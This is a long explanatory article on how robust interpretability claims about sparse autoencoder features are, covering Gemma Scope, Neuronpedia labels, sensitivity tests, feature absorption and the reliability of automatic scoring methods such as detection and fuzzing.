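# How robust are claims that sparse autoencoder features are interpretable?

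## What does it mean to call a feature interpretable, and why was the claim in doubt?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a few active units, called features, chosen from a very large set. Most features have a short verbal label, such as "dashboard" or "days of the week". These labels make SAEs attractive because someone who can see which features are active on a passage may be able to tell what the model is representing there. The people who build SAEs hope to use this one day to debug hallucinations or prevent deception. These uses depend on the labels being right, but a label that fairly summarizes twenty striking examples can still be wrong about most of what the feature does.

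### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of numbers called activations. Researchers first tried to interpret these vectors one number, or neuron, at a time, by collecting the text on which that neuron is most active. This often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron is called polysemantic if it is active on several unrelated concepts, where a concept is any property of text that a person can name. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its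 own direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at once.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Let x be an activation vector of n numbers. An encoder turns it into M feature activations, with M much larger than n, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

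The matrices W and the vectors b are what the SAE learns. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and f(x) gives the strength with which each feature is active. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the active features, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for a lower count. In the JumpReLU variant, σ leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and sets it to zero otherwise.

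The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and has no term for whether those features match concepts. It is reasonable to hope that the features will make sense to a human reader, but someone has to check after training.

### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

For a long time few people outside the large companies could do the checking on a modern model, because SAEs are expensive to train. In August 2024 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind released a large open set of them for Gemma 2, Google's family of openly available language models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, put the cost at over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. The main release holds more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. It covers every layer and sublayer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters,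 and selected layers of the one with 27 billion. (The paper calls the features latents, to keep the units of the SAE apart from the concepts that the language model itself may represent.)

Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so language models write most of the labels on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts Gemma Scope. According to the site's documentation page *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia gives a feature's strongest activations to a model such as GPT-4 and asks for a short explanation. A language model scores some of these explanations out of 100. Each feature's page also shows its top examples (the passages on which it is most active), the tokens it makes the model more or less likely to output next, and the share of all tokens on which it is active. Visitors can test the feature on their own text.

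Feature 20156 in layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B is a typical case. Neuronpedia lists two explanations for it: "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", by GPT-4o mini, and "dashboard", by a Gemini model. The feature promotes spellings of "dashboard" most strongly, and "Dash" and "DASH" considerably less. It is active on 0.003% of tokens, which is fewer than a hundred tokens if the percentage comes from the 24,576 passages of 128 tokens that the Neuronpedia page draws on.

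The feature looks very clear, but the two explanations conflict. A sentence about a car's dashboard fits one and hardly fits the other. We can tell which is right, if either is, only by testing the feature on such sentences.

### Four claims behind one label

Someone who calls this feature interpretable, and names it the dashboard feature, could be claiming any of the following.

- The top examples share a concept. The passages on which the feature is most active all concern dashboards. Anyone can check this in a minute, although which passages come out on top depends on the collection of text.
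- The explanation fits all and only the activations. On any text, the feature is active where there is a dashboard and inactive where there is none. Two proportions measure this. Specificity is the share of the feature's activations that fit the concept, and sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the concept on which the feature activates. An explanation is faithful if its predictions hold up beyond the examples that the explainer, the model that wrote it, had in view.
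- The score measures that fit. A high automatic score means that specificity and sensitivity are both high.
- The model uses the feature for that concept. Changing the feature's value changes the model's output in the way that the label would lead one to expect.

One of these can easily hold without the others. A feature's top examples could all concern dashboards while its weaker activations fall on the word "dash" in a recipe. An explanation could match every activation while the feature has no effect on the model's later layers. Bricken and colleagues set a demanding standard. The description of when a feature is active should make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including text written to test it, and should agree with the feature's effects on later layers. Much of the evidence people cite for interpretability concerns the top examples alone, or a score.

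### The release's own evidence

The evidence for Gemma Scope came from a companion paper, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024), which compared JumpReLU SAEs with two other designs, Gated and TopK. The team trained 81 SAEs, each with about 131,000 features, covering every combination of the three designs, three levels of sparsity, and three sites in each of layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Five human raters each judged one feature from every SAE, for a total of 405 judgments. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning active on one concept. The set-up follows *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which the raters saw features in random order and without knowing which SAE had produced them.

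The ratings appear in a chart showing the share of each answer, with confidence intervals but no percentages in the text. The team concluded that raters found features from the three designs about equally interpretable. It was sensible to establish this before choosing a design for a large release, but it is weak evidence about the features of Gemma Scope. Only 135 of the judgments concern JumpReLU features, drawn from 27 SAEs with about 3.5 million features in total. A sample of that size can estimate an average share to within about eight percentage points, but it can't show whether any particular label is correct. Raters also saw only passages on which the feature was active, though these covered the whole range of activation strengths. They could therefore notice activations that did not fit a feature's apparent meaning, but they could not detect poor sensitivity, because they never saw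 fitting texts on which the feature stayed inactive.

The other half of the evidence is the simulation score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, devised it at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 served as the explainer: it received passages together with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then served as the scorer. It received the explanation and some passages, without the true activations, and predicted the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

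score = cov(a, s) / (sd(a) · sd(s))

It equals 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Explanations and their scores depend a good deal on which passages are used. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes on this work, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 passages through the model and wrote each explanation from the top 20, because strong examples gave better explanations than random ones. Random passages were hard to use for scoring because most neurons are inactive on most text, which leaves little to predict, so the team also reported scores on a mixture of top and random passages. The team defined an ablation score, which measures how far the model's output shifts when simulated activations replace the true ones. This comes closer to testing whether the explanation captures what the model uses, but it takes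 a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation instead.

According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI also acknowledges that these explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on unfamiliar text.

Researchers nevertheless applied the method to SAE features with little change from how it had been used on neurons. Anthropic used it on the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* and later used something similar on features of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash to both write and score explanations for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. Average scores differed only slightly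 between SAE designs, far less than scores varied between features within each design.

Two details of that study limit what we can conclude from its scores. First, the scorer predicted activations on the same passages that the explainer had used. The scorer did not see the true values, but the test still shows only that the explanation is a usable summary of those passages, not that it holds for other text, as a faithful explanation must. Second, the team also ran the procedure on an SAE with random weights. The scores were markedly worse, but their average was still clearly above zero, so some correlation appears even when an SAE has learned nothing.

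Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of the quality of an SAE or its features. Their closing list of open problems includes the question "How robust are claims about the interpretability of SAE features" under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", with a reference to a paper from the year before.

### An audit of neuron explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's best explanations on new text. They drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. They read each explanation strictly, as the claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the concept and on no other.

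The researchers built two sets of test sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. If the explanation is correct, the neuron is active on all of them. For the second set, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 classified each as fitting the explanation or not. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

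Even for the explanations that OpenAI's own measure had ranked highest, Huang and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.64 (which they call precision) and a specificity of 0.50 (which they call recall), in the senses used above. So about a third of the texts that fit the explanation left the neuron inactive, and half of the neuron's activations fell on text that did not fit. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday, inactive on one about Thursday, and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations were still better than chance, since F1 was zero when the team paired neurons with explanations at random.

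Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and so narrow a range weakens any correlation, so this result does not settle whether a score of 0.9 means more than a score of 0.2. But among explanations that scored above 0.8, a higher score did not indicate a better fit.

Huang and colleagues explain with a small example how a poor explanation can earn a high score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000", and that the explanation reads "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with top activations and five at random. The top five all contain "2000", and the scorer correctly predicts activity there. Only a passage with "2001" can expose the mistake, and it has to turn up among the random five. If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance of that is

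1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, an explanation that is half wrong can get a perfect score. Rarer strings hide better still: at one text in a thousand, the chance of catching the error falls to half a percent. A test that draws its strings from the explanation itself would include "2001" in half of its sentences and find a sensitivity of 0.50 at once.

The same gap favours labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every activation and is wrong about most other uses of the word, which a small sample may not contain. (Detection and fuzzing, two later tests, have the scorer pick out activating passages or tokens instead of predicting strengths.)

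The explanations can also be vague, which matters because "all and only" has a definite meaning only if the concept does. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it is unclear whether that includes pasta. Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not predict activity on a question mark. Because of this vagueness, Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

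They also tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in question. They used interchange interventions, in which the model processes one prompt while the experimenters overwrite chosen neurons with the values those neurons had on a different prompt. For example, if a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and the chosen neurons represent the year, then overwriting them with their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team built similar tasks around numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that together covered 27% of OpenAI's explanations. They then compared three ways of choosing which neurons to overwrite: by GPT-4's explanations, at random, and by how closely a neuron's activation tracked the relevant tokens.

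On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had no more effect than random ones. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better, but still far worse than choosing by activation. The same layers therefore contained neurons that affected the answer, but the explanations failed to identify them. This failure may be partly due to the neurons themselves, because the team never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and even the effective sets contained hundreds of neurons.

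All of this concerns the neurons of one model, GPT-2 XL. When Gemma Scope appeared, it was not known whether it also held for SAE features. Neurons are often polysemantic, and SAEs are meant to avoid this, so if polysemanticity caused most of the errors, features should do much better in the same audit. But the arithmetic of "2000" and "2001" does not depend on the unit being a neuron. It applies to anything labeled from its top examples and scored on a handful of passages, and SAE features were labeled and scored in much the same way.

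DeepMind's next release, in December 2025, was a set of SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), replaced the human raters with an automatic classification test. It listed the same question as open without testing it, and again cited Huang and colleagues. By then, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

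## Do a feature's strongest examples represent everything it responds to?

Researchers were inferring a unit's meaning from its top examples before SAEs existed, and evidence against the practice also predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested it on the neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google. Of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 of the final layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a new football stadium. In a collection of novels, the top examples described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

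Neuron 221 was not unusual. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, the team made lists of the ten sentences that activated them most. Two annotators reviewed these lists alongside lists of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists and 14% of the random lists. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The team also made lists for 33 random directions in BERT's activation space. There is no reason to expect these directions to mean anything, but both annotators found a pattern in 82% of their lists. The samples are too small for the difference between 80% and 82% to matter. But if random directions pass this test about as often as neurons do, passing it is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning.

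The problem comes from looking only at the strongest examples. The activation of a direction v on a sentence with vector x is the dot product x · v, so the sentences with the highest activations are those furthest along v. The top ten sentences out of 164,246 are the most extreme 0.006%. BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar content, so whichever way v points, these ten are likely to be close together and have something in common. The pattern they share is real, but it may reflect their region of the space more than the direction itself. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so changing the dataset changes which group of similar sentences lies furthest along v. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to the annotators, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others.

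In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest took 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. Leaving out the furthest 10% did not remove the illusion, though. Some directions kept their meaning across all four datasets, so directions can have meanings, but those meanings should be checked on more than one dataset.

SAE features are in one respect easier to check than BERT's neurons, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, whereas a neuron in BERT's final layer has a nonzero value on every sentence. This makes it practical to sample a feature's activations from strongest to weakest and see how weak an activation can be and still fit the concept.

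### From the strongest activations to the weakest

Bricken and colleagues tested a few features at different activation strengths, using features whose concepts a simple program can recognize. One of them responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were Arabic. That share was 98% where the activation was above 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active, though even 25% is nearly 200 times the share of Arabic in the training tokens. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, ten random examples with activations above 6 were all DNA, but the program did not recognize many of the weaker examples as DNA. Some of these were DNA sequences that it missed because they contained spaces or punctuation.

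Because no simple program can recognize a discussion of neuroscience, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the language model Claude 3 Opus to judge features of another model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four features, Opus rated how well the text fitted the feature's explanation at about 1,000 activations. The strongest activations all fitted closely, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transit infrastructure was weakly active on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts.

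Both teams picked features with clear concepts, so these results probably make SAE features in general look better than they are. But Templeton and colleagues also ran the same rating on randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

### Can weak activations be ignored?

Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned about weak activations. They expected the weakest to mean little, and had observed that rounding them down to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. (The learned threshold in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs has a similar effect.) They also argued that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. Bricken and colleagues made the same argument for the Arabic feature. When they weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

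This argument is strongest for the single-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that for larger models the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics. Later layers take the whole activation vector as input, so a feature can affect them even at a tenth of its maximum. Suppose that a feature in a later layer responds to the sum of two earlier ones, one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for praise. If we understand the bridge feature only at high values, we can say what the later feature is responding to when someone praises the bridge, but not when both inputs are weak. Many weak activations could also add up to a large effect.

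Whether a feature's strongest examples represent the rest depends largely on why the other activations are weak. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example of the concept the text is. In either case, weak activations carry information that a good explanation of the feature should cover. Weak activations could also be closer to noise, either because the SAE separates concepts imperfectly or because features whose directions are not quite at right angles interfere with each other. Or the explanation may be slightly wrong, with the error showing most among weak activations. A curve of specificity against activation strength looks much the same in all of these cases.

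Researchers who want to ignore weak activations can limit their claim to say that a feature tracks its concept above a stated threshold. That claim holds for the Arabic feature at a threshold of 5, but the label alone implies a stronger claim that does not hold, that the feature is active on Arabic and nothing else.

Even if strong activations matter most, the features that contribute most to the total activation may not have the best labels. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates of other features. A few features can supply a sizeable share of the activation. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands,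 supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. An average interpretability score that counts every feature equally hides the problem because there are so few dominant features.

### Explanations that are too broad

Sometimes the feature is specific but its explanation is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which introduces a language model trained to write better explanations, describes two such cases. Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature referred to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature at all. Texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another feature's explanation referred to third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to demonstrate its own method, so they are not evidence of how common such errors are.

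The second error arises because every top example contains "Hates". Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, the examples fit both the broad explanation and the narrow one. A film title with a different verb would distinguish the two, because only the broad explanation predicts that the feature is active on it. More examples with "Hates" would not help, and neither would a random passage about tax law, where both explanations correctly predict that the feature is inactive.

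Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature. An explanation is too broad if it predicts that the feature will activate on these sentences. The team also replaced single-phrase explanations with ones that have several components, so that a polysemantic feature can have a separate description for each of its concepts. A tree-based procedure then refines the explanation over several rounds. The new format and procedure both improved the quality of explanations, and the close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

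A more accurate explanation with several components can show that a feature is less interpretable than it seemed. If it takes three unrelated components to predict when a feature is active, the explanation may be faithful, but the feature does not stand for one concept. Such explanations can also overfit, since enough components could describe almost any set of examples, so testing on new text matters even more than it does for a single phrase.

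### Texts that fit the concept but leave the feature inactive

Sensitivity needs a separate test because activating examples, strong or weak, can't show that it is poor. Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was difficult to measure rigorously at scale. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

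Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test that works for thousands of features. For each feature, it has three steps:

1. Collect 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample in which stronger activations are more likely to appear. Each example is cut down to the activating token with ten tokens on either side.
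2. Show the examples to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write ten new texts that share whatever the examples have in common.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them on which it is active.

If the examples all mention watermelons, for instance, the new texts should too, and a sensitive feature should be active on nearly all of them. The prompt for the language model that writes the texts includes no explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation can't cause a failure. In preliminary trials, adding an automatically generated explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the explanations were sometimes too general.

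The team sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. After filtering, 2,061 remained, and most scored well. Of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the texts they should have responded to. Of these 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The automatic score correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24).

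Low sensitivity could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. At least one annotator was an author of the study, but the blinding reduces the risk of bias. The way the texts were generated may still explain the result for three of the eight features with zero sensitivity, because those texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no context before them.

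The filter is a bigger limitation. It removed features that were too rare to yield 15 examples, and features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their own shortened examples. The second condition was included because a feature that needs a long context will fail on short texts however sensitive it is. But on a separate collection of 112 SAEs, this condition raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The 6% therefore comes from the fifth of the features that were frequent and simple enough to test. How the other four fifths would do on longer texts is unknown.

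With that caveat, features seem to be more sensitive than neurons. Average sensitivity in the Gemma Scope SAEs was between 0.85 and 0.94, compared with 0.64 in the 2023 audit of OpenAI's best neuron explanations. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the audit built its test sentences from the explanations, so errors in the explanations could lower its score as well as neurons' failures to respond.

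Sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, which have more features. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when the team corrected for how often features are active, and it appeared in seven SAE designs, including one intended to avoid the known problems of wide SAEs. The filter removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages cover a smaller share of the wider SAEs' features. But the trend held for every cutoff the team tried.

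### Absorption

One well-understood cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that is inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and showed that it follows from how SAEs are trained.

Suppose the model represents a text about algebra as m + a, where m is its direction for math and a is whatever is particular to algebra. If an SAE has one feature for m and another for a, both must be active to reconstruct this vector. If the algebra feature's direction is instead m + a, that feature can reconstruct the vector alone, and the math feature can stay inactive. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature, which lowers the training objective by λ, the penalty for each active feature.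 Training therefore favours a math feature that is active on geometry but not on algebra.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial setting with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, as algebra does with math, the feature for the more general direction did not activate wherever the specific one was present.

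They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope. Feature 6510 of a layer 3 SAE seems to be active on words that start with S, and it classifies such words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The "starts with S" component of feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes about as much. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. When the team first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that feature 1085 supplies the "starts with S" information for "short" in place of feature 6510.

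Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, more often in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity in Gemma Scope was lower in wider SAEs and, at a given width, in those with fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues think their absorption measure underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is weakly active.

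Absorption leaves the information in the SAE. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar with their Arabic feature, which was inactive on the prefix "al-" exactly where another Arabic feature was active. Someone looking at all the active features together could still tell that the text was Arabic. But someone relying on a single feature, for example to detect deception, is at risk because its label doesn't show which cases it misses.

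Small changes to an input, even ones that preserve its meaning, can also switch features on or off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this in TopK SAEs to competition between features. A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest scores on each token, so a feature near the cutoff can drop out because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer features to paraphrases from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the SAE's width made almost no difference.

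That is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowered sensitivity and that more active features went with higher sensitivity. The type of SAE can't fully explain the difference, because their width result also held for TopK SAEs. The GPT-2 SAEs were much smaller, with at most 12,288 features, and the features counted as rare there have activation frequencies of 0.5% to 5%. Those would be very common in Gemma Scope, where the dashboard feature is active on 0.003% of tokens. A paraphrase may also replace the word that a feature responds to, in which case the feature should be inactive. Until someone runs both tests on the same SAEs, it seems safer to say that sensitivity depends on how an SAE is built than to single out width as the cause.

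## Do automatic scores show that an explanation is right?

On a feature's page, it is hard to see weak activations that don't fit the explanation, or texts that fit it but don't activate the feature. Neuronpedia visitors usually have only an automatic score to tell them whether an explanation holds beyond the top examples. The first such score was the simulation score. Two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, are now common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced both, along with Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source labelling software.

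### How detection and fuzzing work

Both tests treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, so predicting where a feature is active matters more than predicting how strongly. Detection has four steps:

1. Collect short passages on which the feature is active and others on which it is inactive. The EleutherAI team used 100 of each, taking ten activating passages from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength.
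2. Give the scorer the explanation and five passages in random order.
3. Have the scorer answer 1 for each passage that it expects to activate the feature and 0 for each of the others.
4. Compare the answers with the feature's true activations.

Fuzzing marks tokens in each passage. In activating passages it marks the tokens where the feature is active, and in the other passages it marks arbitrary tokens. The scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. If the explanation is about the tight end position in American football, "tight end" fits and "about" does not.

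A common way to turn the answers into a score is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ [P(yes | active) + P(no | inactive)]

Activating and inactive passages have equal total weight in the score, so a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, regardless of how many passages are activating. A scorer that accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 95 of 100 inactive ones gets 0.875.

P(yes | active) estimates specificity, but P(no | inactive) is much weaker evidence about sensitivity. Inactive passages that fit the explanation, like those with "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example, are usually too rare to turn up in a random sample. This may be one reason Tian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between sensitivity and an automatic score.

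Very bad explanations do score lower than better ones. Random explanations had a median of 0.51 on both tests, while Delphi's explanations for a Gemma Scope SAE had medians of about 0.75. In one case, an explainer given only the examples that activated a feature most strongly described it as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explainer given examples of all activation strengths added "buff" and the television show "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

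An explanation can also do well on one test and badly on the other. Delphi explained one Gemma Scope feature as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" fits. It scored 0.43 on detection, below chance, because many inactive passages also contain such a verb. The explanation identifies the right kind of token but leaves out the context in which the feature activates.

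### Would a second run give the same score?

These tests require choosing a collection of text, a sample of passages, an explainer and a prompt. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such choices matter by scoring about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and then changing one choice at a time. It used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity, which measures whether the texts that fit an explanation are the ones with the highest activations.

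They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It equals 1 if each feature gets the same score in every run. It is near 0 if one feature's scores vary as much between runs as scores vary between features. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

| Score | New examples, Pythia | New examples, Apertus | Reworded explanation, Pythia | Reworded explanation, Apertus |
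|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes a feature's simulation score, which is reassuring because the meaning stays the same. But drawing new activating examples from the same text makes the score almost unpredictable. Both results would make sense if features' scores differ mostly because of which passages happened to be sampled for each feature, since rewording keeps those passages and a new draw replaces them.

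New examples also lead to new explanations, so the scores could vary partly because some explanations are better than others. However, the explanations stayed similar by two automatic measures even where the scores varied a lot.

Average scores hide this variation. Across four collections of text, from general web pages to computer code, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another only about as much as two random lists would. With 250 features, two random lists of ten usually share one feature or none. A researcher who picked the highest-scoring features for further study would therefore pick almost entirely different ones after a new draw.

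Van der Ben and colleagues tested reliability, not validity, so a score that passed their checks could still be consistently wrong. They used one scorer and one layer per model, and tested no Gemma Scope features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. SAEBench's automatic interpretability score is the average detection score of 1,000 randomly chosen features. Five runs on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 features, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs are scored once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

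That noise is small, but averaging over 1,000 features shrinks random error by a factor of about 32. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. If the errors are independent, that is consistent with each feature's score varying by about 0.06 from run to run. An average can therefore be precise enough to rank two SAEs even when the scores of individual features are imprecise.

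Chanin could not check whether more accurate explanations get higher scores. He tested other metrics on artificial data whose true features are known, but those features have no meaning in words to explain. In one control, he shuffled the decoder so that every feature had another feature's direction, and the average score stayed at 0.790. This is because the score depends only on when a feature is active, not on the direction it adds to the model's activations.

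### Passing the test without reading the explanation

A scorer should do well only if it uses the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules that do well without using the explanation, drawing on fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

A typical run has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. Each activating passage is a window of 17 tokens centred on the feature's strongest activation, which is therefore at token nine. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the maximum in the window, so token nine nearly always has a mark. An inactive passage has no peak, and the software chooses which tokens to mark with a random number generator. It resets the generator for each passage, so the marks land in the same places in every inactive passage of a run, and almost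 never on token nine.

This allows a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text: answer yes if token nine is marked. Across 500 random features and 1,001 runs, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

The rule's exact score is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software's code but had to infer which version had produced them, so it is unclear where the marks fell in the inactive passages. If they fell at random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers on only about half of the runs. A rule that just counts the marks does not depend on where they fell. It scored 0.969, because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

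The scorers seem to have rarely used the token-nine shortcut. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 passages where the token-nine rule gives the wrong answer. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with no mark on token nine, and they rejected all five inactive passages that had one, although 16 passages are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks, since their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting works well.

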